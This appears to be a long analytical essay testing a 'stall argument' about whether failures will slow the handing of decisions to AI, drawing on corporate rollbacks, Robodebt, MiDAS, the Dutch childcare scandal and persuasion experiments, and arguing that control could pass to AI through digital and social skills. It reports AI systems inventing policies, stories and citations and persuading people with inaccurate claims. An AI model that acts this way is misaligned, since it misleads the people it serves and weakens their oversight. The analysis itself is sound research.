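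The voice bot may have worked well on the calls it took. The bank misjudged how many calls would be left for people, and the union says managers admitted they hadn't expected the increase in calls to last for months. So it was the managers who had a poor model of the business, and employees about to lose their jobs corrected them. Such corrections become less likely as automation proceeds, because fewer employees are left on the phones to notice a problem.

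By May 2026, the bank's chatbot was resolving almost nine in ten customer conversations without an employee's help, according to Information Age's *AI drives fresh CommBank job cuts*. Bloomberg reported that hundreds of people who worked on the bank's chat service had lost their jobs as AI took over more of it. They worked for a contractor in Johannesburg, so the Australian union probably had little power to protect them. The Straits Times' *Top Australia bank CEO says AI will mean smaller teams* reports that Matt Comyn, the bank's chief executive, wrote in May that smaller teams would do some of the work and that there was no point in pretending otherwise.

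Two other cases that Ivanova describes fit the stall argument better, and in both the mistakes were obvious. McDonald's tried using AI to take drive-through orders and dropped it after mistakes such as adding bacon to ice cream, although this took three years. Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy. The airline argued that it wasn't responsible for what its chatbot told people, and it paid the customer $880 only because a tribunal forced it to.

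### How often companies abandon AI agents

Most figures on abandoned AI projects come from companies that sell software, and the figures vary widely. Sinch, which sells customer messaging services, surveyed more than 2,500 business leaders for *Pilot purgatory is over* (2026). Nearly three in four said their companies had shut down or rolled back an AI agent that communicated with customers. Jitterbit (2026), which sells automation software, surveyed companies that had begun using AI, and only 2.5% reported a failed project or a negative return.

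Both results could be true, because a company can withdraw a faulty agent, fix it and call the project a success. In Sinch's survey, 62% of companies had customer-facing agents in production. If this figure and the 74% who had withdrawn one are shares of the same group, at least 36% had withdrawn an agent and also had one running. According to ITPro's *AI agents aren't cutting it in customer service*, 88% expected to have agents in full production within a year.

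The most common reason for withdrawing an agent was concern about exposing customer data, at 31%. Invented answers and risks to the brand came next, at 22%, and only these have much to do with a poor world model. TechRadar reports that Sinch interprets the withdrawals as a sign that companies monitor their agents well. That would support step 3, but Sinch sells such systems and so has a reason to prefer this interpretation.

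Companies also pull back because agents are expensive. In a 2026 survey by the accounting firm KPMG, 49% of organisations had questioned, delayed or scaled back AI agents over their cost, according to PPC Land (2026). Questioning the use of agents is a very weak form of pulling back. The same organisations still planned to spend an average of $188 million on AI over the next year, about the same as they had planned a few months earlier.

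Rehiring is harder to measure. Information Age lists IBM and Klarna as companies that replaced staff with AI and then hired people again, but examples like these can't show how common this is.

### Using a tool and handing over a decision

The stall argument is about handing decisions to AI, but most adoption figures only count the use of tools. About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60%. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) reports that 53% of American employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it daily. Someone who asks a chatbot to shorten an email every morning counts as a daily user but hands over almost no decisions.

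AI use is growing faster in large companies than in smaller ones. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) estimates that adoption among these large American companies has more than quadrupled from 5% in 2022, with technology firms far ahead of the rest. In the McKinsey survey, the share of respondents at companies with at least $1 billion in revenue who reported scaling up AI agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year, while the share at smaller companies stayed at about 22%. The agent figures are a closer measure of delegation than counts of chatbot users, but a company can use agents widely and still have a person approve everything they do.

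Google DeepMind reported that by October 2026 AI wrote most of its production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). By these figures, the company has handed most of the writing to AI but only about an eighth of the steering. The 88% may exaggerate human control, because steering can mean redesigning a change or just typing a short instruction and accepting the result.

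Delegation has gone further in customer service, where Commonwealth Bank's chatbot handles most conversations alone. The effect on jobs has been much smaller so far. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (Revelio Labs, October 2026) puts call centre employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline coincided with the rise of AI chatbots, but they may not have caused it. In the Philippines, contact centres and similar firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to the industry association's figures in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (November 2026). Counting conversations also overstates the importance of delegation, because many of them are simple. Siemiatkowski's example is a customer asking whether a payment to Klarna went through.

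### Why firms adopt AI before they know it pays

Profits don't explain the spread of AI very well. In the survey by Tinkoff and colleagues, 37% of respondents attributed at least some of their company's operating profit to AI, about the same as the year before. Yet the share whose companies were scaling up AI rose from 38% to 44%, and 80% said AI had improved their own productivity. Some of them may be overestimating their gains, as the programmers in METR's study did. Others may really be faster but spend the saved time on work that earns the company nothing.

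In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued that organisations in the same field grow more alike even when this doesn't make them more efficient. They attributed this to laws, shared professional training and imitation. When managers don't understand a technology well or are unsure what they want from it, they copy organisations that seem successful.

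An IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives fits this explanation. According to Ivanova, 64% said that the risk of falling behind drove them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood the value. Only one in four of their AI projects had delivered the promised return.

Imitation can create something like competitive pressure even when AI doesn't work well. An imitator only has to believe that its rivals are gaining, so delegation can go ahead even where step 1 is false. But imitation could also support the stall argument. If a few admired companies publicly gave up on AI, others might copy them without checking whether their own systems worked well.

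Investors may add to the pressure. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* finds that technology firms with more advanced AI adoption tend to have a higher Tobin's q, a company's market value divided by the cost of replacing its assets. Investors may be rewarding companies for using AI, or highly valued companies may have more money to spend on it. Klarna had a particular reason to care about investors when it boasted about its AI savings, because it was preparing for its stock market debut in September 2025.

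Another reason to carry on is sunk costs, the money a company has already spent and can't get back. These shouldn't affect the decision, but a manager who has championed an expensive system may keep it to avoid admitting a mistake. In a study of abandoned AI systems, *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026), researchers asked practitioners about projects their organisations had dropped and projects that continued although the practitioners thought they should have stopped. In the projects that continued, someone noticed the problem but the organisation carried on anyway, so step 3 succeeded and step 4 failed.

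Companies can also have good reason to persist through early losses. The S&P 500 study found a "J-curve" among companies that had built AI deeply into their operations, in which profitability first falls and later rises. A company whose profits have fallen can't easily tell whether it is paying for a reorganisation that will soon raise them or for a system that will never work, because its accounts may look the same in both cases. A few bad quarters are therefore weaker evidence of failure than the stall argument requires.

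### Stall, slow start or steady spread?

Large companies adopted agents earlier than smaller ones and are now expanding their use faster. If AI's failures were causing a stall, use should instead level off or fall, especially among the companies with the most experience. The flat 22% at smaller companies is the closest thing to a stall in these figures, but a lack of money or technical staff, rather than bad experiences, may be holding them back. About a fifth of all respondents in the McKinsey survey said operating costs had limited their use of AI.

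Companies are steadily adopting AI tools. They seem to be starting slowly in handing over decisions, and managers have overestimated how fast this would happen. In 2025, 32% of McKinsey's respondents expected AI to reduce their company's workforce within a year, but only about half that share reported a reduction a year later. In 2026, the share expecting a reduction rose to 39%.

One year's figures are not enough to distinguish a slow start from a partial stall. Repeated measurements like Google DeepMind's would help. The delegation of programming has probably stalled if people still have to steer nearly nine in ten code changes after several more generations of models, but it was only slow to start if that share falls every year.

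Klarna and Commonwealth Bank both pulled back from using AI in customer service and then gave it more of the work, which is evidence against a lasting stall in that field. But they mostly used it for simple questions, where a wrong answer usually does little harm and the customer can ask again. Their experience is therefore a poor guide to what a company would do after an AI approved a disastrous loan or acquisition.

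## Are failures noticed when governments delegate?

People who depend on a government office can't switch to a competitor, so governments face little of the pressure that can make a company pull back from automation. In three well-documented cases, people objected to an automated system's errors, and officials kept using it for two to eight years.

### Three systems that misread people's lives

The Australian government began the Robodebt scheme in 2015 to recover welfare overpayments. Benefits there depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the scheme relied on yearly incomes from the tax office. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the Department of Human Services spread each yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. Anyone who had reported less had to explain the difference.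 If they couldn't, the department demanded money back.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and lives on benefits for the other half. Her average is A$1,000 a fortnight, so averaging makes it look as though she hid A$1,000 in every fortnight she was out of work, even though all her reports were correct. In Austaxpolicy, an expert who wrote a report for the later Royal Commission points out that averaging works especially badly for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

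The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million of it, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021).

Michigan's unemployment agency made a very similar mistake. In October 2013 it introduced MiDAS, a computer system that could decide by itself that a claimant had committed fraud. According to the appeals court ruling in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute* (FindLaw), the system used logic trees, which are chains of if-then rules. It made a finding of fraud when a claimant failed to return a questionnaire or gave certain answers to its multiple-choice questions.

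The agency also averaged wages over a quarter, so someone who worked in January and claimed benefits in March could appear to have hidden earnings. This averaging accounted for 72% of the reversals in one batch of cases, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Northern Express (2025) describes an even more trivial mismatch. A woman whose part-time job paid her every two weeks halved each payment to report a weekly income. Her employer's weekly figures differed from hers, and MiDAS treated the difference as fraud. It took her a year and a half to clear her name.

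About 40,000 people were falsely accused of fraud, according to *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024). The Associated Press (2017) reported a widely known error rate of 93% for cases the computer decided alone. The final review, reported in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017), reversed 85% of such findings. It also found that most of the reversed cases involved real overpayments to people who had not meant to cheat, but MiDAS had labelled them as fraud, which carried a heavy penalty.

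The central error in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal was also a misjudgment of motive. From 2012, the tax authority treated parents as fraudsters if they had filled in a form incorrectly or paid too little of their share of childcare costs, according to NL Times' *Parents faced 'unprecedented injustice' for years in childcare subsidy scandal* (2020). A risk-detection algorithm helped it choose whom to investigate, and officials regarded dual nationality as suspicious. About 26,000 people were wrongly treated as deliberate frauds, according to Bouwmeester's *System failure in the digital welfare state* (2023).

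One mother had to repay €1,500 a month, more than she earned, and fines raised her debt from €30,000 to €170,000. The authorities then took her two daughters into care, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024). Courts removed 3,104 children from affected families, though some removals may have had other causes.

### Who noticed, and who could stop it

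| System | In use | Warnings while it ran | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | July 2015 to November 2019 | Press criticism, tribunal rulings | Advice from the government's own senior lawyer |
| MiDAS fraud decisions | October 2013 to August 2015 | Claimants' appeals | The agency, after press coverage |
| Dutch fraud policy | 2012 to about 2020 | Parents' court cases, a 2017 ombudsman's report | Journalists, a few MPs and a change in court rulings |

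Step 3 of the stall argument, that people see the failures and blame the AI for them, partly held in Australia. By the end of 2016, critics were attacking the averaging method itself and suggesting that it was unlawful. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services had already advised in late 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might not comply with the law. The proposal that went to the cabinet a few months later didn't mention averaging, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that an official had intentionally misled colleagues while preparing it.

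The department paused the scheme in January 2017, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent watchdog, investigated. A second official intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who concluded in April that the scheme complied with the law. The scheme then ran for another two and a half years. Public criticism had led to the inquiry, but the inquiry did not correct the scheme because the Ombudsman depended on information from the departments under investigation.

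Successful individual appeals didn't stop the scheme either. The judge who approved the latest settlement notes that a tribunal repeatedly rejected averaging as proof of a debt (Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*), but the government continued the scheme. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) later recommended publishing important tribunal decisions and alerting senior officials to them. Without such a system, each person who won could clear one debt while the department kept sending out thousands more.

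Many victims in the other two countries had trouble finding out what had gone wrong. Dutch parents lost their allowance without being told why. Kohl, a law professor who represented some of the victims, writes in *Automated Stategraft* that Michigan sent some accusations to addresses that were years out of date, and that the finding became final if nobody appealed within 30 days.

Step 4 requires that those who chose to delegate suffer from the failures. In these cases they gained from the failures, at least at first. In Michigan, claimants found to have committed fraud had to repay their benefits plus a 400% penalty, so someone who had received $10,000 owed $50,000 before interest. The fund that collected penalties and interest grew from $3 million to more than $69 million in about a year. The state therefore gained money from false accusations, and a higher error rate made the system look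 more successful.

The Dutch and Australian governments had similar incentives. *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the report of a Dutch House of Representatives inquiry, found that money recovered from claimants encouraged officials to look for more fraud even where none existed. MPs and journalists had also pushed for a tough policy. The Australian government expected the package that contained Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt.

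Refunds and two settlements eventually cost the Australian state about A$1.4 billion, most of what it had hoped to save. But taxpayers bore the loss, and much of it came after the ministers responsible had left office. In Michigan, the appeals court ruled that two supervisors at the agency were immune from the claims against them. Officials have very little reason to stop when the loss comes a decade later and falls on other people.

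### The case that the system worked

A defender of the stall argument can reply that ordinary institutions ended all three schemes. MiDAS stopped making fraud decisions on its own after 22 months. According to its vendor, officials asked about turning it off only when it had become "a big enough issue in the papers". In the Netherlands, newspaper and television reporters spent years on the childcare story with the help of a few persistent MPs, and the highest administrative court changed its strict position in October 2019. The tax authority scrapped its risk model in 2020 because the model was discriminatory, according to NL Times. The whole cabinet resigned in January 2021.

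Courts and elections also revealed more of the truth over time. In 2021, the judge who approved the first Robodebt settlement saw little evidence that officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and thought a "stuff-up" more likely than a conspiracy. A new government, elected in 2022, set up a Royal Commission, which published thousands of documents. These allowed the victims to reopen the case and allege deliberate or reckless misconduct. In June 2026, the court approved a new settlement of up to A$548.5 million, on top of the A$112 million from 2021.

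Governments also changed their rules after these failures. The US Department of Labor now tells states not to let such systems make determinations without human review, and Michigan cut its penalty from 400% to 100%. In a legal settlement, the state also agreed to keep collecting wage records that show which week the money was earned, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer determined fraud cases* (2017). This repairs the system's grounding, because it uses a record of when people worked instead of a guess. Australia has changed how departments prepare budget proposals and how they respond to the Ombudsman.

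This is good evidence that democracies can correct such failures, but weaker evidence that they do so in time. Robodebt started in July 2015, one month before Michigan switched off automatic fraud decisions that rested partly on the same averaging error, so one government didn't learn from the other's mistake. The Dutch prime minister's party won the election two months after the cabinet resigned. Three years later, the parliamentary inquiry concluded that the underlying patterns were still in place and that more scandals could follow. There is also a selection effect, because the record contains only schemes that somebody exposed.

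Like Klarna and Commonwealth Bank, Michigan withdrew one use of automation but kept buying more. The state hired the consultancy Deloitte to build a replacement for MiDAS, at an estimated cost of $78 million.

### What simple rules can tell us about current AI

Robodebt and MiDAS were fixed rules, and the Dutch algorithm was an older statistical model, so none of them resembled a modern language model. Robodebt's assumption that people earn the same amount every fortnight came from the officials who designed it. These cases therefore provide almost no evidence about step 2, which concerns how well AI understands the world. A current model that could read payslips might well have detected that a claimant worked only in the summer.

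The cases do bear on steps 3 and 4, which are about how people respond to errors, whatever produces them. But current AI could make errors either harder or easier to challenge. Robodebt made one mistake hundreds of thousands of times, so the mistake was easy to describe and a single legal opinion could end it. A language model may make a different mistake in each file, which leaves no single formula for a court to reject. But it can also write out reasons for each decision, which the Dutch parents lacked. Those reasons would help only if they reflected how the system had reached its decision.

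### Officials who check the machine's work

Governments often respond to scandals like these by requiring a person to approve each decision. This protects people only if the reviewer checks each decision properly. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without proper checking, even when other information suggests it is wrong.

Michigan's review provides rare large-scale evidence on human checking. In 22,589 of the cases, MiDAS flagged the claim and an investigator then looked at it. The agency later reversed 44% of the fraud findings that investigators let through, about half the reversal rate for findings made by the computer alone. The rate may be lower because investigators caught many errors, or because they received the clearer cases.

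Carelessness is probably not the main explanation. Staff had some involvement in all the cases in the batch where 72% of the reversals came from averaged wages. The agency accepted averaging at the time, so staff were checking the computer's answer against the same mistaken rule, and even a careful official would have approved many of those findings.

Experiments on automation bias in government have mixed results. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three such experiments in the Netherlands with 2,854 people. Participants saw a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other information that pointed against it. They followed the algorithm no more than they followed the expert. In the second experiment, people were more willing to accept advice that matched a stereotype about a group, whether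 it came from the algorithm or the expert. This pattern did not appear in the third experiment, which tested 1,345 civil servants shortly after the childcare scandal. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

That gives the stall argument some support, because it suggests that officials learn from a well-publicised failure. It seems to conflict with the tutoring experiment in *AI Knows Best?*, where wrong AI labels misled people, but that experiment had no human adviser for comparison. Both results are therefore consistent with people trusting any confident adviser too much. An official who trusts software as much as a human expert still lets the software settle the decision, and software can advise on far more cases in a day than an expert can.

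### What governments have handed to AI since 2025

Reports about governments using current AI often exaggerate its authority. In most well-known cases, the AI drafts, screens or advises, and a person remains formally responsible.

In 2025, Deloitte wrote a report for the Australian government on the computer system that penalises jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. The report cited academic works that don't exist and contained an invented quotation from a judgment in a Robodebt case. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, spotted the errors. Deloitte then disclosed that it had used a language model and agreed to refund part of its fee of about A$440,000, the Associated Press reported that October.

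The AI had no power to decide anything here, and the government said the report's recommendations still stood. Step 3 worked unusually fast, within weeks of publication, because anyone with a library catalogue can check whether a book exists. Nobody in the department seems to have caught even the invented citations, and a weak argument with real citations would have been much harder to catch.

The US Department of Transportation has gone further by using AI to draft regulations. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the department had already used Google's Gemini on an unpublished aviation rule, and that its top lawyer had told staff that rules only needed to be "good enough". Officials still have to approve each draft, and proposed rules normally go through White House review and public comment, so the AI has authority over only the first draft. But a reviewer who gets a finished draft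 tends to correct what is on the page and may not notice what is missing. If the department also produces rules faster than its experts can read them, the final rule will often be close to the AI's draft.

In January 2026, Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people, began a trial called WISeR in six states. Private companies use AI to help judge, before treatment, whether Medicare should pay for certain procedures. Only a human clinician may refuse a request, but the companies earn a share of the money Medicare saves on care it judges wasteful. They can therefore profit from a wrong refusal, much as Michigan profited from false accusations. Unlike MiDAS, WISeR has some safeguards, since doctors can resubmit a request and Medicare takes the quality of the companies' decisions into account. Whether the clinicians are independent in practice will depend on how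 many requests they have to review in an hour.

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI avatar called Diella as a minister and said that it would award all public tenders, according to the Greek news site Reporter.gr. Diella had started that year as a virtual assistant that helped people obtain official documents on the government's website. Rama argued that software has no friends and can't be bribed, which is a serious consideration in what he called "a country of cousins" (quoted in Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026)).

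Diella's real authority appears to be much smaller. MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* reports that the government would not delegate procurement exclusively to it. There is no good public evidence that it has settled a tender by itself. In *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, the journalist Sula (2026) calls it a smokescreen for a plan to embezzle money. According to Zëri's *Rama* (2026), Rama emphasised accessible services and an accountable state when he spoke about Diella at the United Nations in September 2026. The best-known legal challenge comes from the actress whose face and voice the avatar uses, and does not concern tenders. She is suing for €1 million, and a Tirana court refused to suspend Diella while the case continues.

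MIR Online also argues that an incorruptible machine protects the government politically. If a tender goes wrong, the minister may blame the software, promise to update it and stay in office. This points to a gap between steps 3 and 4.

### Why policy is the hardest case

The systems described so far mostly make decisions about particular people, and someone can usually check those decisions. For example, a payslip shows whether a woman worked in March. No similar record shows whether a decision about tax rates, school curricula or defence was right.

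Suppose a government follows an AI's bad advice on payroll taxes, and the employment rate is half a percentage point lower each year than it would have been. Other causes, such as interest rates, trade and the weather, move the rate up or down by about one point from year to year. Averaging over n years reduces the typical error from these causes to 1/√n points. To be fairly sure that the half-point loss is real, the government needs an error of at most a quarter of a point, which takes 16 years of data.

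Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that one year's ups and downs don't carry over into the next and that the government knows what the employment rate would have averaged without the new tax. Nobody can observe that average once the country has adopted the tax. Economists estimate it from similar countries or earlier years, and they often disagree. By the time they have an answer, both the government and the AI have probably changed.

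The same difficulty applies to human advisers, whose bad policies can also go unnoticed for decades. Governments could switch to AI without proof that it is better, because it is fast and cheap and writes convincing memos. These qualities count for more when nobody can measure how good the advice is. A defender of the stall argument therefore can't assume that governments without such proof have no reason to switch. Officials who stop drafting policy themselves may also become worse at judging it.

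Governments can use trials to test some policies. They can introduce a new rule in randomly chosen districts and compare those with the rest to get a fair estimate of what would have happened without it. This works for job training or reminders to pay tax, but hardly for an exchange rate or an alliance. The trial must also measure the right thing. Robodebt began as a pilot, but counting the money recovered could not have revealed the error, because a false debt counted as a saving once somebody paid it.

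The institutions that ended the three schemes need evidence that particular people were harmed. A court needs a person who can show that a decision harmed them, and a journalist needs a victim with a letter that is plainly wrong. Someone who can't find work because of a badly designed tax has no such letter. Voters may punish the government for high unemployment, but they would do the same if the advice had been good and the world economy weak.

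## How much control could pass to AI with only digital and social skills?

Digital and social skills are those used to work through software, text, speech and negotiation, without handling physical objects. An AI with only these skills could still take over many of the decisions that steer a society, because the people who make them today rarely handle physical objects either. The main reply to the stall argument is therefore that people could lose control even if AI remains clumsy at physical tasks.

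### Most control already runs through words and screens

A loan officer helps decide which businesses a town will have by reading applications, credit histories and accounts, and sometimes making a phone call. Fund managers move money between companies whose factories they have never seen, and recruiters and buyers work largely by email. Physical work also becomes rarer towards the top of an organisation. The chief executive of a supermarket chain, for example, reads a summary of the stock other people have counted and sends instructions back.

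Kulveit and colleagues expect firms to hand AI many decisions, including hiring, investment and the choice of suppliers. Algorithms already make a small share of these decisions in trading and logistics. Software also controls what a firm's staff can approve, change or see.

In government, officials settle benefit claims from files, lawyers draft bills and advisers write memos. Kulveit and colleagues think politicians may come to ask AI which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law says. But some of the state's power is physical and depends on police officers and soldiers, who can refuse an order.

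Culture consists almost entirely of words, sounds and images. Algorithms rank the posts in people's news feeds, and AI writes a growing share of them. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI companions to spread because they offer unlimited patience and affection, which few people get from others. More and more people already describe chatbots as close friends. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) cautions that whether deferring to an AI disempowers people depends partly on whether the AI distorts their values or their view of reality.

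These decisions differ in how much they depend on facts from outside the computer:

| Decision | What people work from now | What someone still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Lending | Applications, accounts, credit histories | Whether the business is what it claims to be |
| Hiring | CVs, tests, interviews | How the applicant behaves at work |
| Purchasing | Sales figures, price lists, emails | What is on the shelf |
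| Benefit claims | Forms, payslips | Jobs and changes nobody has declared |
| Drafting laws | Statutes, consultation replies | How the current law works in practice |
| Ranking a news feed | Clicks and viewing time | Almost nothing |
| Companionship | What the user says | Almost nothing |

For the last two, the system mostly needs the user's reactions, which it gets within seconds. For the others, a firm or ministry has to arrange a supply of facts.

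### Staff and sensors can supply the grounding

Suppose a shop starts the week with 40 cartons of milk, receives 60 and sells 72. The till and the delivery scanner record the sales and deliveries, so the ordering software calculates that 28 cartons are left. On Sunday a clerk counts 25. The software corrects its record and estimates that three cartons went missing that week through theft, breakage or scanning errors. The clerk's count took a couple of minutes and grounded the software's record in the actual stock, without the clerk making any decisions.

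Sensors can do more of this work every year. A thermometer can show that a fridge has failed, and a bank feed can show whether a customer has paid. Where a sensor is too expensive, an employee with a phone can check. At the San Francisco shop, a clerk could tell a floor cover from a coaster when the AI manager couldn't.

This weakens step 2 of the stall argument, that AI with a poor world model will run things worse than people. An AI that can't see the shelf can still be a good manager if someone tells it what is there. Human executives depend on reports too, and use audits and spot checks to catch false ones.

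Employees can report late, carelessly or dishonestly, which gives them some power over an AI manager that can't check their reports itself. The AI also has to ask the right questions, since people don't volunteer facts they consider obvious.

### Agents that bargained for their owners

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) shows how little information people may need to give an AI agent before it can act for them. In December 2025, the company's Claude model interviewed 69 employees in San Francisco, for less than ten minutes each, about what they wanted to sell and buy and at what prices. Each employee then got an AI agent with a budget of $100. For a week, the agents advertised, haggled and closed deals on Slack without going back to the employees for approval. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items.

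The employees then brought in their belongings and swapped them in person. People supplied the facts at the start and did the physical work at the end, while the agents decided what to buy, from whom and at what price.

One employee's agent bought him the same snowboard he already owned. Claude had judged his taste very well but had no information about what he had at home. One more interview question would have prevented the mistake. Another agent invented a story about moving into a new home while arranging for an employee to spend a day with a colleague's dog, though the outing still went ahead.

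Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market that did not lead to real exchanges. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5 or on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. People with Opus agents completed about two more deals on average. Among items that sold in at least two versions of the market, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. The same broken folding bike sold for $65 with an Opus agent and $38 with a Haiku agent.

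The people with worse agents didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Haiku's deals 4.06 and Opus's 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. If the model made no difference to people's preferences, a split at least this favorable to Opus would occur about one time in six.

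This weakens step 3, in which people see the failures and blame the AI, because a buyer who overpays by $2.45 still gets the snowboard and can't know what a better agent would have paid. Instructions on how to bargain also made little difference. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but mainly because they had set higher asking prices. The owners influenced the deals through the facts and prices they gave in the interview.

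However, the market was friendly, and the participants were volunteers at an AI company. The experiment shows that AI can negotiate acceptably, but nobody compared the agents with people bargaining for themselves, so it doesn't show that AI negotiates better than people.

### Winning arguments without being accurate

Researchers have compared AI with skilled people at persuasion, but the largest experiments tested AI alone. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared the results with those of a control group that had no such conversation.

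The average set-up moved people 9.4 points towards the position the AI argued for. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions moved people by an estimated 15.9 points, and those who had disagreed at the start by an estimated 26.5. A conversation with GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive than a 200-word text by the same model.

AI may be poor at predicting what a given individual will do next month, but it didn't need that ability, or much understanding of the particular person, to change people's minds. Giving it information about the participant, such as their age, politics and reasons for their view, added less than one point to the effect. Telling it to use facts and evidence raised the effect more, from 8.3 to 10.6 points.

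AI didn't need to be accurate to persuade people. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 78% of the time under other instructions but 62% of the time when told to persuade with information. In the most persuasive set-ups, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The false claims were probably a by-product of making so many claims, since telling a model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive.

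A poor model of the world therefore did little to make the AI less persuasive. It matters more in managing a shop, where false beliefs about eggs lead to unsold stock.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. The humans included ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

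AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points, the canvassers by 5.9 and randomly chosen people by 8.2. None of the human persuaders did clearly better than the AI. The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but the debaters still lost by 4.1 points.

The AI's advantage came from speed. A debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. Participants were also bad at spotting falsehoods. Whether they felt a persuader had lied had almost no relation to the share of its claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 is a perfect match). Few people could check 37 claims during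 a 14-minute chat, so step 3 fails here almost completely.

### From opinions to money and votes

The researchers also tested donations, because people can express an opinion in a survey without giving anything up. They recruited 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children, and gave each participant a £1 bonus to keep or donate. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by about 7 pence and talking to the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

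Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested whether talking to an AI led people to sign real petitions with their name and email address. Across two experiments with 14,779 British adults, the conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. Most of the extra signatures came from people who already sympathised with the cause. The set-ups that changed the most minds were not the ones that produced the most signatures, so we can't assume that results about opinions also hold for actions.

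AI chatbots can also persuade people more than political advertising does. In Chen, Kalla and Le's *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a short video raised support for an immigration policy by 13.5 percentage points and chatbots raised it by 20.3, though people spent longer with the chatbots. Views of candidates seem harder to change. AEI's *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* describes a study in which about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. That was still about four times the average effect of the adverts tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections.

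The persuasive effects fade with time. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and there was no detectable effect on a new donation decision. These participants were also paid to talk. According to PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, few people choose to talk to political chatbots, which greatly limits the chatbots' influence at present.

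Both limits matter less for an assistant that people already use every week. In the 2025 experiments, about 40% of one model's effect remained after a month. Suppose a person has one such conversation a month, each adds 10 points, and 40% of the total shift lasts until the next. The shift would level off at about 17 points after each conversation and 7 before the next. This assumes the tenth conversation works as well as the first, which is probably too generous. But repeated exposure is realistic, because hundreds of millions of people talk to general chatbots each week, some of them about politics.

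In all of these experiments, a person told the AI what to argue. Using AI this way shifts influence to campaigns with good AI and to the companies that build it, not to the AI itself. People delegate control when they give the AI only a goal and let it choose the message. If a charity's only goal for its system were to raise donations, or a platform's only goal for its feed were to keep people watching, the system would determine what millions of people hear.

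### Would physical work keep people powerful?

One objection is that an economy also needs physical work. Houses need builders and patients need nurses, so people would keep their wages and bargaining power as long as robots are clumsy.

Economists call this a weak-link argument. When a product needs several steps and all of them must go well, the worst or scarcest step limits the whole. The economist Michael Kremer developed one version in 1993 and called it the O-ring theory, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In its simplest form, the value of the output is the product of the quality of every step:

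output = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

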